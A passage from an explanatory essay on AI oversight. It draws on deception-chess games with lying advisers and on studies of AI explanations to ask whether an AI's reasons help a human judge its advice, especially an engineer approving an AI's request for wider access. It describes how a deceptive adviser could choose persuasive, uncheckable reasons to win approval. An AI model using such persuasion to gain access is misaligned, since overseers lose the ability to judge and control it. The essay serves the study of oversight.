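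Either of the last two results is plausible. A hostile adviser has to recommend moves that look good but fail a few turns later. It can copy anything a friendly adviser writes, but a justification gives the player more chances to notice that the move is bad. The strongest move can also look bizarre to a human, so a friendly adviser that can't justify it may have to suggest a weaker move that the player will trust.

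Suggesting a move without giving reasons helps a lot when the player doesn't doubt the adviser. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong chess program advised a weaker one. One well-timed move raised the weaker program's average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. People may gain less, because they have to play on from a position they may not understand. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that chess programs' evaluations often have limited practical value for human players.

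### Games with lying human advisers

In 2023 a LessWrong user called Zane organised a version of the test with human advisers. *Deception Chess* (2023), his report on the first game, describes a player called Alex taking on a chess program somewhat stronger than he was. Alex had three advisers who were stronger than the program. One of them, Zane, was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make Alex lose. They all discussed the moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours.

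Alex won without working out whom to trust. At the end, he thought one of the liars was 70% likely to be the honest adviser. He had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers and avoided positions that looked risky. He also treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, which was sensible because one of them had to be honest. He found it much easier to judge a suggested move than to think of a good one.

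Alex could not reliably tell from his advisers' reasons which of them were loyal. On move 21, one liar wanted to stop Alex from playing the move that the liar thought was best, so he made up a warning that Alex's queen would be trapped. Alex believed him. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real and that the honest adviser had been supporting a serious mistake. Later in the game, Zane recommended a sacrifice that he thought would win easily, but Alex refused it because it looked like a trick. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have kept suspicious-looking moves to himself.

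Alex won despite misjudging his advisers. In a second game, a beginner who also had one honest adviser and two liars lost. One of the liars urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but time was running out, and the beginner took the rook and lost his queen on the next move. After the game he correctly identified both liars, though somebody first had to remind him that there were two.

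Zane never organised a third game, and two are far too few to estimate how often people can cope with lying advisers. The players differed in skill, and the beginner also struggled with chess notation. One of Alex's liars spent the first half of the game building trust, but the computer opponent collapsed before he could exploit that trust. Most importantly, the advisers could give reasons in both games, so there is no game without reasons for comparison.

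In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) used a format that more people could join. He wrote the arguments for both an honest adviser and a lying one, then asked LessWrong readers which adviser they believed. In one position, all three readers who chose a move chose the liar's, although Willis admits that the honest adviser's move was only slightly better.

In another position, a reader questioned both advisers at length and became 75% confident that the liar was honest. He played the liar's move, which left him about two pawns behind, according to a chess program. The honest adviser's move would have put him two ahead, and two moves he had thought of himself would have kept the game level. Because the possible gain and loss were equal, following the advice made sense at any confidence above 50%, so his choice was reasonable given his mistaken belief. He had noticed in the earlier position that he could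 not check a line of play beyond about three moves. This time he tested several parts of the liar's plan but never asked about the one capture that refuted it.

### Sincere advice with and without an explanation

Larger experiments supply the comparison that the chess games lack. Their AI advisers are often wrong but are not trying to mislead anyone.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about each case and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation for the prediction, and the others saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether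 they had been right.

The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy. They did lead people to follow the AI more often, most clearly when the style was neutral. The extremely persuasive style had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as right ones. This breakdown was exploratory, but it would explain why following a mostly accurate AI more often did not make people more accurate. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who read a persuasive explanation, though this difference could be due to chance.

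In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated right and wrong advice more precisely. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with help from an AI that judged 75% of the cars correctly. Some also read the AI's reasons, and some saw separate verdicts that the AI had reached from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone.

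| Added to the AI's answer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Share of right advice needed for the addition to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | 33% |
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | 55% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Separate verdicts gained 4.9 correct decisions for every 100 pieces of right advice and lost 6.1 for every 100 pieces of wrong advice, so they help only if at least 55% of the advice is right. The figure for written reasons is less certain, because the increase in wrong advice accepted was small enough to be due to chance. Reasons improved overall accuracy by about three percentage points, but Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right. They found no sign that reasons helped people tell good advice from bad.

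These additions would do worse with an adviser that is usually wrong. Suppose an AI recommends approving all 100 of its requests and only 30 are safe. If an engineer reacted as the car buyers did, separate verdicts would add about three wrong decisions. She might become warier of such an AI, but its wrong recommendations would probably be more convincing than a sincere AI's mistakes.

The separate verdicts raised acceptance only when they agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, but people still treated it as confirmation. Seeing the verdicts conflict did not change their decisions.

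*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. As in the chess test, they committed to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then switch. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. When it disagreed with people's first answer, they switched 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. A right switch gains one correct answer and a wrong switch loses one, so the formula for the chess test applies and gives a threshold of 41%.

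Some participants also saw which facts had most influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as a written explanation, a bar chart, or coloured highlighting in the table of facts.

| Explanation and reader | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% | 49% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% | 42% |
| Bar chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% | 53% |

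Readers without experience of AI did hardly better than people who follow all advice blindly, for whom the threshold is 50%. Experienced readers did better with text, but charts misled them. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Spillner and colleagues compared these groups only descriptively and tested text and charts in a later round with a different AI. But the three formats contained the same kind of information, and only text and charts clearly made people more willing to switch.

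Many participants had barely read the explanations. To test attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the wrong answer, and 87% missed it. The AI had agreed with everybody's first answer in that case, so participants had little reason to read on. An engineer who already means to approve a request may likewise miss a warning in its fourth paragraph.

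None of these AIs was trying to deceive. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and others in which deceptive AI-written explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. A hostile adviser can choose whichever reasons sound best because, unlike an honest one, it isn't limited to true ones.

### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

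Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Their example is an AI that claims there is a way through a maze. A person who has only the claim must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall without knowing how the AI found it.

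The drawing works only when the AI claims that there is a way through, because no single line can prove that there is none. Even then, if the drawn path crosses a wall, she has caught an error but still does not know whether another path exists.

Fok and Weld tested the idea on 29 comparisons from earlier research, looking for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. This happened in all five comparisons where the explanation let the person check the AI's answer. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three people did just as well without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed checking, presumably knowing how each study had turned out.

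Experiments published since then are a fairer test of Fok and Weld's proposal. The explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment interpreted facts that people could already see in the table, and could not settle whether a student would pass. The reasons about used cars might point to a scratch visible to a buyer in the photograph, but they could not prove what the car was worth. The proposal correctly predicts that neither would help people recognise wrong advice.

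The best evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In a preregistered experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Some replies gave only an answer, and others added an explanation, links to sources, or both. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Links increased reliance on right answers by a smaller amount and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

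Wrong answers also misled people less when the explanation contradicted itself. This extends Fok and Weld's idea, because a reader can notice a contradiction without outside evidence. But contradictions are less reliable than links. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and a capable adviser that wants approval will remove contradictions before presenting its explanation. People can also overlook the significance of a flaw they notice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which most people who saw a faulty explanation for a correct answer tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the answer.

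Being able to check an answer also doesn't help people who don't check it. Kim and colleagues mention another study in which people rarely clicked on the links. The beginner in the second chess game could have seen that his queen was under attack, but he was hurrying. How much a person can check also depends on skill. A grandmaster can follow a line of six chess moves and see that it works, but a reader who loses track after three moves has little more than an assertion to go on.

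### Quotations as evidence

A judge who has no time to read a long document could ask an adviser to support its answer with quotations. Fok and Weld consider a passage from a trusted source one of the rare explanations that let people check an answer, at least for simple factual questions. They also list two earlier experiments on multiple-choice questions about long texts. Parrish and others gave people written arguments, which did not help enough to meet Fok and Weld's standard. Bowman and others later let people question the AI, which did help enough. According to Fok and Weld, this is because only the second arrangement let people verify the answer.

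A program can do part of this checking by confirming that each quotation appears word for word in the document. The adviser then cannot invent evidence, and the judge does not have to search for it. But quotations, like other true statements, can mislead by what they leave out, and the program would not detect this. A link that opens the log at the quoted line is safer, because the engineer can read what follows.

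### Reasons in a request for access

The engineer can sort the sentences of a request by asking what each one would allow her to check.

| The AI writes | What the engineer can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Line 2,113 of the protected log shows a disk error." | Open the log and read the line |
| "Access to one table was not enough. Test 14 shows why." | Run the test again |
| "No narrower permission would work." | Try the narrower permissions one by one, since no single piece of evidence can prove this |
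| "My analysis of the logs and my analysis of the code agree." | Very little, because one system produced both |
| "I have weighed the risks carefully and access is justified." | Nothing |

The first two sentences would help her judge the request, and they are short enough to fit within a strict word limit. The last two would mainly make her more willing to approve it. The most important claim is "No narrower permission would work", which resembles the claim that a maze has no way through. She can test this claim on a copy of the server if there are only four permissions to try, but if there are hundreds, she should treat it as unproven, however well the AI argues for it.

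Removing every reason would protect her from the last two sentences, but it would also remove the log line and the test. A newcomer would still need a colleague to explain both.
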